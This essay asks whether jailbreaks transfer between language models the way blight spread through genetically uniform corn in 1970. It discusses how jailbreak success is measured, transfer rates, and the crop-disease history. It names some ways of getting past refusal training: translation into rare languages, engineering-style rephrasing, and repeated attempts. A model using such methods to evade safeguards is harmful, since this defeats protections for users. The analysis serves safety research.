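# Do jailbreaks transfer between language models the way disease spreads through uniform crops?

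## The comparison stated as an argument

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Some jailbreaks written for one company's model also work on other companies' models. This seems similar to crop disease, where a single pathogen can damage a genetically uniform crop across whole regions. The standard example is the 1970 corn blight in the United States. Models from different companies seem to encode text in similar ways, so perhaps they are vulnerable to the same attacks for the same reason that plants of one variety are vulnerable to the same disease. Testing this idea first requires understanding how models learn to refuse, how researchers decide that an attack worked, and what it means for an attack to transfer.

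### How a language model learns to refuse

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, developers adjust its internal parameters until it predicts text well across an enormous collection. OpenAI reports in a public summary that the training data for GPT-6 Astra contains more than 10 trillion tokens from the web, reference works, source code, data partnerships and synthetic text.

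A language model passes text through a stack of layers before making a prediction. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token, based on that token and the ones before it. The list at a given layer is the model's representation of the input. Inputs with related meanings tend to have representations that are close together. Two models can use lists of different lengths, so researchers often compare which inputs are close together in each model instead of comparing the numbers themselves. Representational similarity is how far the two models agree on this.

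A pretrained model continues text and has no particular habit of refusing. Developers teach it to refuse in post-training, first by fine-tuning it on sample answers and then, usually, by rewarding the better of its own answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method as fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals. The model learns to associate refusal with whatever cues accompanied it in the training data. Some of those cues are harmless, which is why safety-trained models also turn down innocent requests.

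Relying on cues can also lead a model to refuse information it would otherwise give. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows OpenAI's o3 model refusing a technical request whose wording suggested bad intent, but fully answering a request for the same information phrased as an engineering problem. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore changed the training reward to the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for the answer's safety and one for its helpfulness, so that a seriously unsafe answer gets no reward however useful it is. A model trained this way may give a partial, general answer where an older one would have refused outright.

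Two models can refuse the same request through different internal computations. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models with three post-training methods and found that the method, as well as the data, changed how a model computes a refusal.

Companies also put other safeguards around the model. Anthropic uses separate classifiers that block dangerous requests, along with access controls and offline monitoring, and it calls anything that gets past the safeguards a "jailbreak". Here the word refers only to getting past the model's own training. Companies can improve that training a great deal from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

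### Deciding that an attack worked

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed on a given model. Researchers call the person or program that labels each attempt the judge. Early studies used string matching, which counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. But a response can avoid those phrases and still contain nothing useful, as Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. Newer judges are trained classifiers or language models that apply written criteria. Mu checked six of them against human labels, and the best one agreed with people on 92.3% of 400 responses. On a harder set that left out plain refusals, one widely used judge was right about only 64.7% of the responses it labeled successes.

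Errors of this kind can make jailbreaks appear to transfer when they don't. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small models with 50 harmful requests each. One attack, which translated the requests into little-used languages, had a success rate of 96.0% by keyword matching and 2.7% when a language model applied stricter criteria. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counted 46, 50 and 48 successes on the three models, while the stricter criteria gave one, three and zero. By keyword matching, then, at least 44 of the requests succeeded on all three models, which would look like nearly perfect transfer.

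The number of tries matters as well. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* at 1%, ninety attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues also sent Llama 2 harmful requests with no jailbreak, a hundred times each, and the stricter judge found at least one success for half of the requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken careless comparisons of success rates to comparing three-year survival under one drug with two-year survival under another. A transfer study that allows ten tries on one model and one on another has this problem.

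### Transfer against the base rate

The source model is the one an attacker develops the attack on, and the target model is another model that the attacker then tries it on. Transfer is success on the target of an attack that succeeded on the source. The natural measure is a conditional probability:

transfer rate = P(success on B, given success on A)

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines the rate this way for attacks on classifiers. It doesn't use the probability that an attack succeeds on both models, because that also depends on how often the attack succeeds on the source. A method that beats A one time in ten could never score above 10%, even if every success carried over to B.

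The conditional rate still needs something to stand against. Suppose someone tries 400 attacks on models A and B, and 100 of them succeed on A. Of those 100, 30 also succeed on B. A transfer rate of 30% sounds like evidence of a common weakness, but it is compatible with two very different situations:

| | B is weak in general | B shares A's weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on B among the 100 attacks that beat A | 30 | 30 |
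| Successes on B among the 300 attacks that failed on A | 70 | 2 |
| B's success rate over all 400 attacks | 25% | 8% |

In the first situation, 25% of all attacks beat B. Knowing that an attack beat A raises the estimated chance that it beats B to 30%, and with 100 attacks a gap of that size would appear fairly often by chance. In the second situation, almost no attack beats B unless it also beats A. The transfer rate is the same in both, but only the second looks like a uniform crop.

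Even in the second situation, the 100 attacks that beat A may simply have been strong ones that would have beaten any model. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise this problem for claims that language models make the same mistakes. Earlier work compared models' agreement with the level expected by chance, given their accuracies. In the simplest version, two independent models with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ should be both right or both wrong with probability *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Jo and colleagues analysed 72 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When they accounted for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

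Their next experiment weakens this case against monoculture. When they applied the same method to OpenAI's models alone, those models looked nearly uncorrelated. The sample had no models that behaved differently, so the method counted anything hard for this family as inherently hard. The correlation returned when they added more varied models. Similarly, jailbreak results from a set of similar models may fit "this attack is strong" and "these models share a weakness" equally well. In the same way, a plant pathologist needs plants that lack a particular gene to distinguish a pathogen that depends on that gene from one that kills almost any host.

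### Where the comparison comes from

Computer security borrowed the idea from farming long before language models. In a December 2005 column, *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer thinks Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the word "monoculture" in that field, in 1997. The argument became famous when *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance had made the world's computers vulnerable to the same worms at the same time. Windows then made up 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly, they argued, because nearly every machine they reached had the same flaws. A spare computer protects against a random breakdown but not against an attack that can reach both machines, so they recommended diversity, following the example of farmers who plant more than one crop.

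Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quotes an analyst named Gartenberg, who did not accept the diagnosis. He argued that any popular system attracts attackers, that interconnection was the real weakness, and that alternatives would also be attacked once enough people used them. Geer himself later conceded that uniformity is attractive because identical machines allow consistent risk management. His arithmetic shows that the case against uniformity depends heavily on infections spreading between machines. If each of *y* computers has a probability *x* of catching an infection from outside, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *x*)^*y*. For a company with 5,000 machines, this passes one half when *x* is about 1 in 7,200. It is the chance of losing the whole company only if an infection spreads once inside, an assumption Geer states.

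*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the word "monoculture" for a different kind of harm. In its model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates, and each can rank them independently or use a more accurate shared algorithm. Both may rationally choose the algorithm and still end up with worse hires on average, because the firm that picks second has no independent ranking of the remaining candidates. This harm can occur without an attacker or a sudden shock. The jailbreak comparison comes from the 2003 argument, in which the danger is a single cause that strikes many hosts at once.

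The argument about language models also assumes, as the Windows argument did not, that different products share the same weaknesses. Millions of people use the same Windows, and millions use the same copy of a model's parameters, so an attack on either product can be expected to work wherever people run it. Whether an attack on one model also works on different models is an open question. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, suspect that overlapping data, near-identical designs and common training methods give outwardly distinct models the same exploitable defects. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* raises a similar concern about teams of AI agents that check one another's work, since the agents may agree only because they have all made the same mistake.

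### Four premises and a conclusion

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Genetically uniform crops fail together because their plants share a susceptibility.
2. Language models, including those of different makers, share internal features.
3. Jailbreaks work by exploiting those shared features.
4. Attacks reach other models as a pathogen reaches other plants.

Therefore transfer should rise with the similarity of the models, and one attack could defeat most of them.

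The claim about crops would be weakened if uniform fields suffered no more disease than mixed ones in the same weather, or if planting density explained the losses better than genes did. The claim is also ambiguous, because genetic uniformity can mean that plants share nearly all their genes or just one susceptibility gene, whose product the pathogen needs or exploits. If a single gene makes plants vulnerable, their overall relatedness is a poor guide to risk, and overall similarity between models might be a poor guide too.

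A skeptic could challenge the claim that models share features by showing that the similarity appears under one measure but not another, or that it holds only among models trained on much the same data. Models might also have very similar features for ordinary text but differ in the few that govern refusal.

The argument depends most on its third premise, that jailbreaks exploit what the models have in common. The similarity has to be one that affects vulnerability, since two plant varieties can have leaves of the same color without catching the same diseases. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) hypothesize that a jailbreak exploits a flaw in how a model represents its input, so models with similar representations should be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They tested this on 20 models, in work that also appeared as *Jailbreak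 Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. A rival explanation is that safety training fails to cover unusual inputs, and attacks transfer when developers happen to leave the same gaps. This explanation would gain support if attacks transferred as well between dissimilar models as between similar ones, after adjusting for the target's base rate, or if making two models more alike didn't change how well attacks transferred between them.

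The premise about spread is easy to overlook because anyone can paste the same text into any chatbot. But in a field, each diseased plant produces the spores that infect its neighbors. The parallel would be weaker if a jailbreak reached only the models people chose to try it on, if makers usually blocked it before anyone tried it elsewhere, or if the classifiers around a product stopped attacks that the model alone would have let through.

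The premises support the conclusion in different ways. If similar models share the features that jailbreaks exploit, that would be enough to make transfer rise with similarity, whatever is true of corn. The comparison with crops gives a reason to expect this pattern and some idea of its size. The spread of jailbreaks affects how much damage they do in the world, but it matters much less in a laboratory test, where the researcher delivers every attack directly.

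The conclusion makes two claims, and the one about a single attack defeating most models is much stronger. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues offer an exact measure for it. Their measure is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together defeat a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the size of the pool. In a pool of ten models with the share set at 90%, the measure is 0.1 if one attack beats nine of them, which is a monoculture in the full sense. If each attack beats only one closely related pair, it takes five attacks to reach that share, and the measure is 0.5. Transfer would follow similarity in that second pool as well, but no single attack would defeat more than a fifth of it.

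## What genetic uniformity did to the 1970 US corn crop

One epidemic is the main evidence for the claim that uniform crops fail together because their plants share a susceptibility. In 1970, southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease that American farmers had considered minor, destroyed roughly 15% of the national corn crop. The ruined fields held many different hybrids, but nearly all of them shared a few genes outside the cell nucleus, and one of those genes made them susceptible.

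### How one cytoplasm got into most of the seed

Hybrid corn is the offspring of two inbred lines. A corn plant has male flowers in a tassel at the top and female flowers in its ears, so it can pollinate itself. To make hybrid seed, a company plants two lines side by side and keeps one from shedding pollen, so that only the other line can pollinate it. For decades, workers did this by pulling off the tassels by hand. The work was done on a large scale, because all the corn in the Corn Belt was hybrid by the end of the 1930s, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025).

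Breeders found a cheaper way, using plants whose cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, stops them from making working pollen. The cytoplasm includes the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and have their own small genome. A corn plant inherits them from its mother. *Cytoplasmic sterility in corn* traces the Texas type to sterile plants that P. C. Mangelsdorf found at the Texas Agricultural Experiment Station in the mid-1930s. Seed companies preferred it to other types because its sterility held up in hot weather, according to Shike's *When the Corn Died*.

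A company could put almost any inbred line into the Texas cytoplasm by pollinating a Texas plant with that line, then pollinating each generation of daughters with the same line. Each cross halves the expected share of nuclear genes from the original Texas plant. After seven crosses, that share is (1/2)⁷, or less than 1%, but the cytoplasm still comes from the Texas plant. Companies did this with many lines, and every hybrid seed that grew on a Texas mother also had the Texas cytoplasm, whatever its father was.

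By 1970 an estimated 85 to 90% of American corn had the same type of cytoplasm, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*, a Purdue University account of the 1970 and 1971 seasons. Art Hooker, a plant scientist at the University of Illinois, described the crop that spring in a statement that Shike reproduces. He wrote that the hybrids came from many inbred lines and varied genetically, but that "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform."

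### Race T and the summer of 1970

The fungus, *Cochliobolus heterostrophus*, had been in the United States since the 1920s. Its older form, race O, attacks corn with Texas or normal cytoplasm about equally and had rarely done much harm. The new form, race T, is extremely aggressive on Texas-cytoplasm corn. According to *Interactions of Corn Tissues with Helminthosporium Blight Fungi*, a Michigan State University doctoral thesis (Comstock, 1971), researchers in the Philippines reported in 1961 that the two kinds of corn differed in susceptibility, and race T appeared in the United States in 1969.

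Unlike race O, race T makes a poison called T-toxin. Haridas, González and colleagues (2023), in *T-Toxin Virulence Genes*, sequenced strains of both races and found the ten known toxin genes scattered through about a million base pairs of DNA that race O lacks. The genes are arranged the same way in every race T strain examined, so the race probably arose only once. Nobody knows where the extra DNA came from, although ten other fungi have versions of most of the genes.

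The epidemic began in Florida in late February 1970 and had spread through Georgia, Alabama and Mississippi by June. Moist winds carried enormous numbers of spores to Kentucky, Tennessee and Missouri, and then into Illinois, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio. By late August the disease had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario. Bauer reports that in good conditions for the fungus, its spots spread and merged until they killed a susceptible plant in 10 to 14 days. The fungus also rotted the ears.

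Terry Williams, then a new research scientist at the seed company Pioneer, had given his father enough seed to plant 15 acres in Indiana with a new hybrid that Pioneer had not yet put into the Texas cytoplasm. Williams told Shike that the field looked so different from the fields around it that farmers drove from all over to find out what his father had done. In badly drained fields of susceptible corn, yields of 10 to 15 bushels an acre were not unusual.

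The size of the national loss is uncertain. Bauer's estimate of about 15% is based on the harvest falling about 700 million bushels short of the government's July forecast of 4.8 billion, but this shortfall includes damage from a severe drought in some areas. Comstock cites an early estimate of 12%, and a recent reassessment by two plant pathologists puts the loss at about 16%.

The loss was much smaller than the share of the crop at risk. Even if every missing bushel came from Texas-cytoplasm corn, those fields lost only about 17% of their expected harvest on average, though some lost nearly everything and others very little. The blog post *Blight is right* (2012) examined a chart of national corn yields, in which 1970 hardly stood out from the long upward trend. With the trend removed, the dip was visible but smaller than those of the 1988 drought and the 1993 floods. The post argued that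 the cause still matters, because genetic diversity can protect against disease but offers little protection against bad weather. A commenter objected that inferring a national disaster from severe local damage was an "extrapolation fallacy". The reply was that extrapolation may be more reasonable for diseases than for extreme weather, because epidemics start somewhere and then build up.

The harvest depended on wind, rain and timing as well as on the plants' susceptibility. A jailbreak transfer experiment tests susceptibility without spread, so it is closer to a laboratory test of which plants the toxin can poison.

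### One gene for sterility and susceptibility

Texas-cytoplasm corn has a mitochondrial gene, *T-urf13*, that other corn lacks. Recombination accidentally created it from pieces of two mitochondrial genes and one chloroplast gene, according to *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* (Condon, Leng and colleagues, 2013). *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* reports that about 88% of the gene's sequence comes from a stretch of DNA that doesn't normally code for protein.

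The gene codes for a small protein called URF13, which sits in the inner membrane of the mitochondrion. A mitochondrion makes usable energy by keeping a difference in electrical charge across this membrane. *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility* explains that when certain molecules bind to URF13, it forms pores in the membrane, the charge difference collapses and the cell dies. T-toxin is one of these molecules, and it cannot form these pores in corn without URF13. Before anyone had identified the protein, Comstock reported that the toxin made mitochondria from Texas-cytoplasm corn swell and work less efficiently but did not affect mitochondria from normal corn.

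The same protein makes the plants male-sterile. Exactly how it does so was still unclear when the tobacco study appeared in 2011, but the defects appear in the tissue that nourishes developing pollen. Breeders who selected for this kind of sterility were therefore unknowingly selecting for the toxin's target.

Male sterility itself did not make corn susceptible to race T. Corn with two other sterile cytoplasms, S and C, resisted it. Some lines have nuclear genes that restore pollen production in Texas-cytoplasm corn, but Colless (1975), in *Influence of different maize genotypes and cytoplasms on resistance to Drechslera maydis*, found that those genes had no effect on the disease.

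*T-urf13* is a susceptibility gene, and such genes make plants vulnerable only to particular pathogens. *Turning Susceptibility into Strength* gives the example of *eIF4E1*, a gene for a protein that some plant viruses use to make their own proteins. Disabling it gave plants strong resistance to pepper mottle virus but none to tobacco etch virus. Likewise, *T-urf13* did not make corn especially vulnerable to race O, so it could spread through the country's seed for years without causing trouble.

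### Different hybrids with the same weakness

Unrelated corn lines with the shared cytoplasm were all susceptible, and near-identical lines differed in susceptibility when only one had it, as we would expect if the cytoplasm was decisive.

Comstock germinated corn seeds in solutions of the toxin and measured how much it stunted their roots. All 17 Texas-cytoplasm lines and hybrids were equally sensitive, and all 45 with normal cytoplasm were about equally tolerant. Halving root growth in normal corn took more than 80 times as much of the purest toxin available as it did in Texas-cytoplasm corn. Comstock also tested six plants that the fungus doesn't infect, including radish, barley, cucumber and tomato. They tolerated the toxin about as well as normal corn did, and far better than otherwise nearly identical corn with Texas cytoplasm.

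Colless got much the same result from natural infection in the field in New South Wales in 1973 as laboratory tests had with the toxin. All 18 inbred lines and six hybrids in the trial were susceptible in Texas cytoplasm and resistant in normal cytoplasm. Nuclear genes did not change whether a plant was susceptible or resistant, but they did affect how fast the disease advanced. It advanced significantly more slowly on one of the Texas-cytoplasm inbreds and somewhat more slowly on another.

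The earliest American field evidence came from Wisconsin and concerned a different disease, which became known as yellow leaf blight. In the fall of 1967, a seed producer near the Hancock research station noticed strange symptoms on his corn. Gayle Worf, a plant pathologist whose recollections the University of Wisconsin-Madison published, traced the symptoms to another fungus, a species of *Phyllosticta*. The disease was common after the cool, wet spring of 1968. In fields where companies crossed two lines to make seed, the Texas-cytoplasm female parents were badly blighted, while the male parents had little damage.

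That alone didn't show that the cytoplasm was responsible, because the mother and father lines also differed in many nuclear genes. So Worf and a colleague, Deane Arny, planted inbreds that differed genetically only in their cytoplasm. Those with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible, and those without it were resistant.

This result came before race T reached American fields, so it is not direct evidence about the 1970 epidemic. *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery* (Condon, Elliott and colleagues, 2018) reports that the yellow leaf blight fungus makes its own toxin and attacks the same kind of corn. The earlier result is in one way more telling, because two different fungi began exploiting the same weakness within a few years of each other, while most of the country's corn had it.

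### Victoria oats

American oat growers had suffered a similar epidemic a generation earlier. In the 1940s, breeders introduced oats with *Pc-2*, a gene from the Victoria oat, to protect against crown rust, a fungal disease. A relative of the corn blight fungus, *Cochliobolus victoriae*, began killing oats that had the gene. The disease was almost unknown before 1944, but in 1947 it cut the Iowa oat crop by 32%, according to *Bipolaris victoriae (Victoria blight of oats)*. It caused widespread destruction in 20 states.

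Crown rust feeds on living plant tissue, and a resistant plant can stop it by killing its own cells around the infection. The Victoria blight fungus feeds on dead tissue. Its toxin, victorin, triggers the same defense, and the fungus consumes the cells that the plant kills. A gene that protects against one disease can therefore make the plant susceptible to the other.

Researchers worked out the details in *Arabidopsis*, a weed that biologists use as a laboratory plant. In it, the protein LOV1 guards a second protein, which victorin attacks. According to *Identification of candidate genes responsible for the susceptibility of apple*, the attack frees LOV1, and the cell dies. The link is less certain in oats. Condon and colleagues describe the oat susceptibility gene as presumably the same as *Pc-2*. *A chromosome-level, fully phased genome assembly of the oat crown rust fungus* still treats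 the relationship as a puzzle, because nobody had isolated a resistance gene from oats.

Victoria blight makes the corn epidemic look less like a one-off. In both crops, breeders spread a gene widely because it was useful, and a fungus that could exploit it followed. Safety training is uncomfortably similar, because it also adds something to a model for protection. This raises the question of whether jailbreaks exploit the same mechanism that makes models refuse. Answering it involves the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations that largely governs whether it refuses.

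Plants can also share a susceptibility because they lack the same defense. A third fungus in the same group, *Cochliobolus carbonum*, makes a toxin that disrupts an enzyme involved in controlling the plant's genes. According to Condon and colleagues, most corn can neutralize this toxin, but susceptible lines lack a working gene for doing so. This resembles the rival explanation of jailbreak transfer, in which attacks carry over because developers have left the same kinds of input out of safety training.

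### How far breeders were to blame

The textbook account blames the 1970 epidemic on carelessness. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, attributes it to over-reliance on the Texas cytoplasm and warns seed companies never to narrow a crop's genetics so far again. Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, argue that this account is unfair and call the epidemic an unusual and unlucky consequence of a technology meant to make seed production more efficient. Zaworski (2024) notes in *Whispers in the Fields* that Pataky once worked for the seed company Monsanto, but the argument should still be judged on its merits.

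In both accounts, the epidemic required the common cytoplasm and a new race of the fungus, and Bruns adds favorable weather. Bauer listed the same three conditions in the early 1970s and held that the epidemic would not have become widespread if any one of them had been missing. There is good evidence for the role of weather. According to Farm Progress (2020), the mild winter before the epidemic let spores survive on crop debris, and June and July were unusually warm and wet in the Corn Belt. The blight spread less in the drought-stricken western Corn Belt, although the corn there was also susceptible.

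The 1971 season is an even better test, because the fungus survived the winter in the Corn Belt and was present earlier than in 1970, and seed companies had enough resistant or partly resistant seed for only about half a crop. Yet yields were the highest on record. In late August, less than 20% of the corn acreage in the main survey area had moderate or severe blight, and only about 5% had severe blight. Bauer mainly credits the weather. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant 10 days to two weeks early, so much of the crop was nearly mature before the disease built up, and a cool, dry spell from mid-July to mid-August held the disease back.

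Resistant seed also helped. Growers had planted 5 to 20% more of it than expected, and they used more where the blight had been worst the year before. By the 1972 planting season, seed companies had gone back to normal cytoplasm and pulling tassels, and race T was no longer a problem. The epidemic lasted one season because the weather spared the 1971 crop while much of it was still susceptible, and removing the susceptibility gene protected later crops.

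The disease also struck corn with this cytoplasm outside the United States. *Recent advances in the population biology and management* reports that South African breeders withdrew the cytoplasm too, after an outbreak there in 1974. This is evidence against blaming the 1970 epidemic on American weather alone.

How much breeders were to blame depends largely on what they could have known and when. When they adopted the Texas cytoplasm, they did not know that it made plants susceptible. Hooker made his statement after seeing the blight in the fall of 1969, when the next year's seed was already in storage. Worf had given his warning earlier, at a meeting of seed producers in the fall of 1968. He suggested returning to normal cytoplasm for seed meant for vulnerable sites, and a major seed distributor berated him. The industry could have changed some of its 1969 seed production in response, but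 Worf was warning about yellow leaf blight in certain fields, not a national epidemic of a different disease.

Balint-Kurti and Pataky therefore argue convincingly that nobody could have predicted that a fungus would acquire a toxin that turned URF13 into a pore. Their argument is less convincing against the charge that the industry exposed nearly the whole crop to one such surprise, because the general danger was already known. Twenty years before the corn epidemic, and a few years after Victoria blight, an oat breeder warned in the Oat Newsletter (1950) that a defect in a very widely grown variety becomes a major menace. The breeder wanted more than one variety in each state, preferably varieties that were not closely related.

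### The uniformity that matters

Avoiding close relatives, as the oat breeder advised, would not have saved the corn. A state could have planted a dozen unrelated hybrids in 1970 and lost them all if each had the Texas cytoplasm. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) defines genetic vulnerability as the condition of a crop that is uniformly susceptible to some hazard because of its genes. By that definition, uniformity alone doesn't make a crop vulnerable, and very dissimilar plants are vulnerable together if they share one susceptible trait. The book's extreme example is the American chestnut, a genetically varied species that a single fungus almost wiped out. Such cases are unusual, according to the book, and most trouble comes from varieties that are also similar overall.

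The corn experiments separate the two kinds of similarity:

| Plants compared | Nuclear genes | *T-urf13* | Response to race T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different inbreds, both in Texas cytoplasm | Different | Both have it | Both susceptible |
| The same inbred in Texas and in normal cytoplasm | Nearly identical | Only one has it | One susceptible, one resistant |

Anyone who predicted disease from overall resemblance would get both rows wrong. The relevant uniformity can only be stated for a particular pathogen. For a pathogen *p*, it is

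*U*(*p*) = the share of the host population that has the gene *p* exploits

For race T in 1970, *U* was between 0.85 and 0.90, regardless of how much the hybrids varied in other ways. When susceptibility comes from a missing defense, as with *C. carbonum*, *U* is the share of plants that lack that defense. *U* measures how much of a crop is susceptible, while weather and spread determine how much of the susceptible part is lost. In trials of crop mixtures, researchers deliberately change *U* and measure the effect on disease.

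Overall genetic similarity is still somewhat useful for predicting which plants will be vulnerable to the same disease, because nobody knows in advance which gene the next pathogen will exploit. If every gene were equally likely to be the one that mattered, the chance that two plants shared it would equal the fraction of genes they had in common. Over many pathogens, close relatives would then be infected together more often than distant ones. For any single pathogen, similarity can be no guide at all, which is especially likely when breeders have put the same useful gene into otherwise unrelated lines.

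The same reasoning applies to language models. If jailbreaks exploit many different features, models with similar representations should share more weaknesses on average, though similarity would only weakly predict whether any one jailbreak transfers. If most jailbreaks exploit the same feature, transfer depends on whether both models have it.

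## How much genetic diversity protects a host population

The 1970 epidemic had no proper control, because nobody had planted a comparable region with a mixture of cytoplasms. To measure how much uniformity adds to disease, researchers must expose uniform and diverse populations to the same pathogen under the same conditions. Biologists use the term "monoculture effect" for the tendency of uniform populations to suffer more disease. They have looked for it in wheat, rice, bumblebees, water fleas and bacteria.

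### How a mixture slows an epidemic

A farmer can make a crop more diverse by mixing seed from varieties that differ in resistance but are similar enough to grow together. A fungal spore can infect almost any plant it reaches in a field of one susceptible variety, but in a mixture many spores land on plants they cannot infect. Castro (2001), in *Cultivar Mixtures*, explains that susceptible plants stand farther apart in a mixture, and that the resistant plants between them catch passing spores. A spore that fails to infect a plant can also trigger defenses that partly protect the plant against other strains. Varieties of different heights may also change the humidity around the leaves.

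Genetic diversity may prevent few infections in one generation of the fungus, but the effect compounds. Suppose each infection causes four new ones in a field of a single susceptible variety. One infection leads to 4, then 16, 64, 256 and, in the fifth generation, 1,024. If half the plants are immune, each infection causes only two new ones, because half the spores that would have caused infections land on immune plants. The fifth generation then has 32 infections.

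In general, let *R* be the number of new infections that each infection causes in the pure stand, and let *m* be the share of plants that are susceptible. Starting from one infection, the number in generation *n* of the mixture is

(*Rm*)^*n* = *m*^*n* × *R*^*n*

The factor *m*^*n* comes from a model that K. J. Leonard published in 1969. In it, *m* is the same quantity as *U*(*p*), the share of hosts that have the gene a pathogen exploits. The outbreak dies out if *Rm* is below 1, or equivalently if *m* is below 1/*R*. If *R* is 4, the outbreak dies out when less than 25% of the plants are susceptible.

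The model also predicts that the growth rate of an epidemic falls linearly as the logarithm of *m* increases. In a chapter of *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (Mew, Borromeo and Hardy, 2001), the plant pathologist C. C. Mundt reports that experiments on several leaf diseases of cereals have confirmed this.

The arithmetic rests on several assumptions. There is one strain of the pathogen, and every plant is either fully susceptible to it or immune. The plants are thoroughly mixed, and spores land on each kind in proportion to its numbers. No spores arrive from outside, the weather doesn't change, and the disease is still rare enough that spores seldom land on already infected tissue. A plant's susceptibility doesn't depend on its neighbors.

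Real fields break most of these assumptions. Many of the spores from an apple tree land on the same tree, so mixing apple varieties should help less than mixing cereals. Neighbors can also change how susceptible a plant is. *Plant neighbour-modulated susceptibility to pathogens in intraspecific mixtures* (2021) reports an experiment in which one wheat variety and one rice variety were each grown beside nine different neighbors. One of the wheat neighbors and two of the rice neighbors reduced the plant's own susceptibility by about 30%. Dilution cannot explain that effect, because the experiment did not let the disease spread between plants.

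The value of 4 is also low for a fast-spreading disease. For stripe rust, a fungal disease of wheat, Mikaberidze (2016) estimated that one infection causes about 30 more in a large field. If half the plants were susceptible, each infection would still cause about 15 more, and the outbreak would die out only if fewer than about one plant in 30 were susceptible. Farmers can expect a mixture to slow such a disease but not stop it. The mixture's advantage shrinks late in an epidemic, when a single-variety field has little healthy tissue left to infect and infection in the mixture is catching up.

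### Trials with rice, wheat and barley

One of the largest trials took place in Yunnan, in southwestern China, where the cool, wet climate favors rice blast, a fungal disease. Farmers there grew glutinous rice, which is highly susceptible, and hybrid rice, which mostly resists the disease. Zhu Youyong and colleagues, whose account also appears in Mew and colleagues, first planted different varieties in adjacent plots, but blast was still severe in the susceptible rice. In another part of the same county, farmers planted a row of glutinous rice after every four rows of the hybrid. This design, based on a local practice dating back to about 1983, controlled blast far better.

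In 1998, the researchers extended this pattern to all 812 hectares of rice in five townships. At each of 15 sites, they divided a field into three plots, one with the mixture and one with each variety alone. Blast on the heads of the glutinous rice was 94 to 99% less severe in the mixtures than in the single-variety plots. Mixing helped the hybrid less, making its blast 1 to 25% less severe in 1998 and 59% less severe on average in 1999, when the trial covered 3,342 hectares. Rice Today's *Mix and interplant* reports that the yield of the glutinous variety rose by 89%.

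Some of this success came from drier leaves rather than genetic diversity, because blast needs moisture. The glutinous plants were 35 to 40 centimeters taller than the hybrid, and air moved more freely around them when they stood in single rows. Castro reports later measurements in which pure stands of glutinous rice had 100% humidity at eight in the morning on 20 days, compared with 2.2 days for the mixture. Dew covered 84% of the leaf area in the pure stands and 36% in the mixture.

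Wheat trials have found smaller benefits. In 2012, Huang and colleagues pooled 11 papers on stripe rust and found that mixtures reduced it by 28.0% on average, according to the European Commission's *Single-Impact Fiche*. The reduction was larger where the disease was more intense, perhaps because those epidemics had gone through more generations.

Adding varieties helps up to a point. In wheat plots at three locations, two-variety mixtures had 31% less stripe rust than the average of the same varieties grown alone. The reduction was 42% with three varieties, 49% with four and 48% in the only five-variety mixture. This comparison is stricter than the one in Yunnan, which compared the susceptible variety in the mixture with the same variety grown alone, because it shows a benefit only if the mixture has less disease than the average of its components.

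A mixture can occasionally have more disease than the average of its varieties. *Understanding the effect of component proportions on disease control* (2023) reports that levels of a fungal leaf disease in barley mixtures ranged from 8% above the average of the two varieties to 69% below it. The only increases were in two mixtures that contained 95% of one variety and 5% of the other.

The share of East Germany's barley land sown with mixtures rose from zero in 1980 to 92% in 1990, while the severity of powdery mildew, another fungal disease, fell from 50% to 10%. Nobody kept a comparable region unmixed, so other changes in farming or weather may have contributed. Still, Mundt writes that mixtures generally perform better on farms than in small experimental plots, where spores drift between neighboring treatments and obscure the difference between them.

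### Crops, other experiments and wild populations

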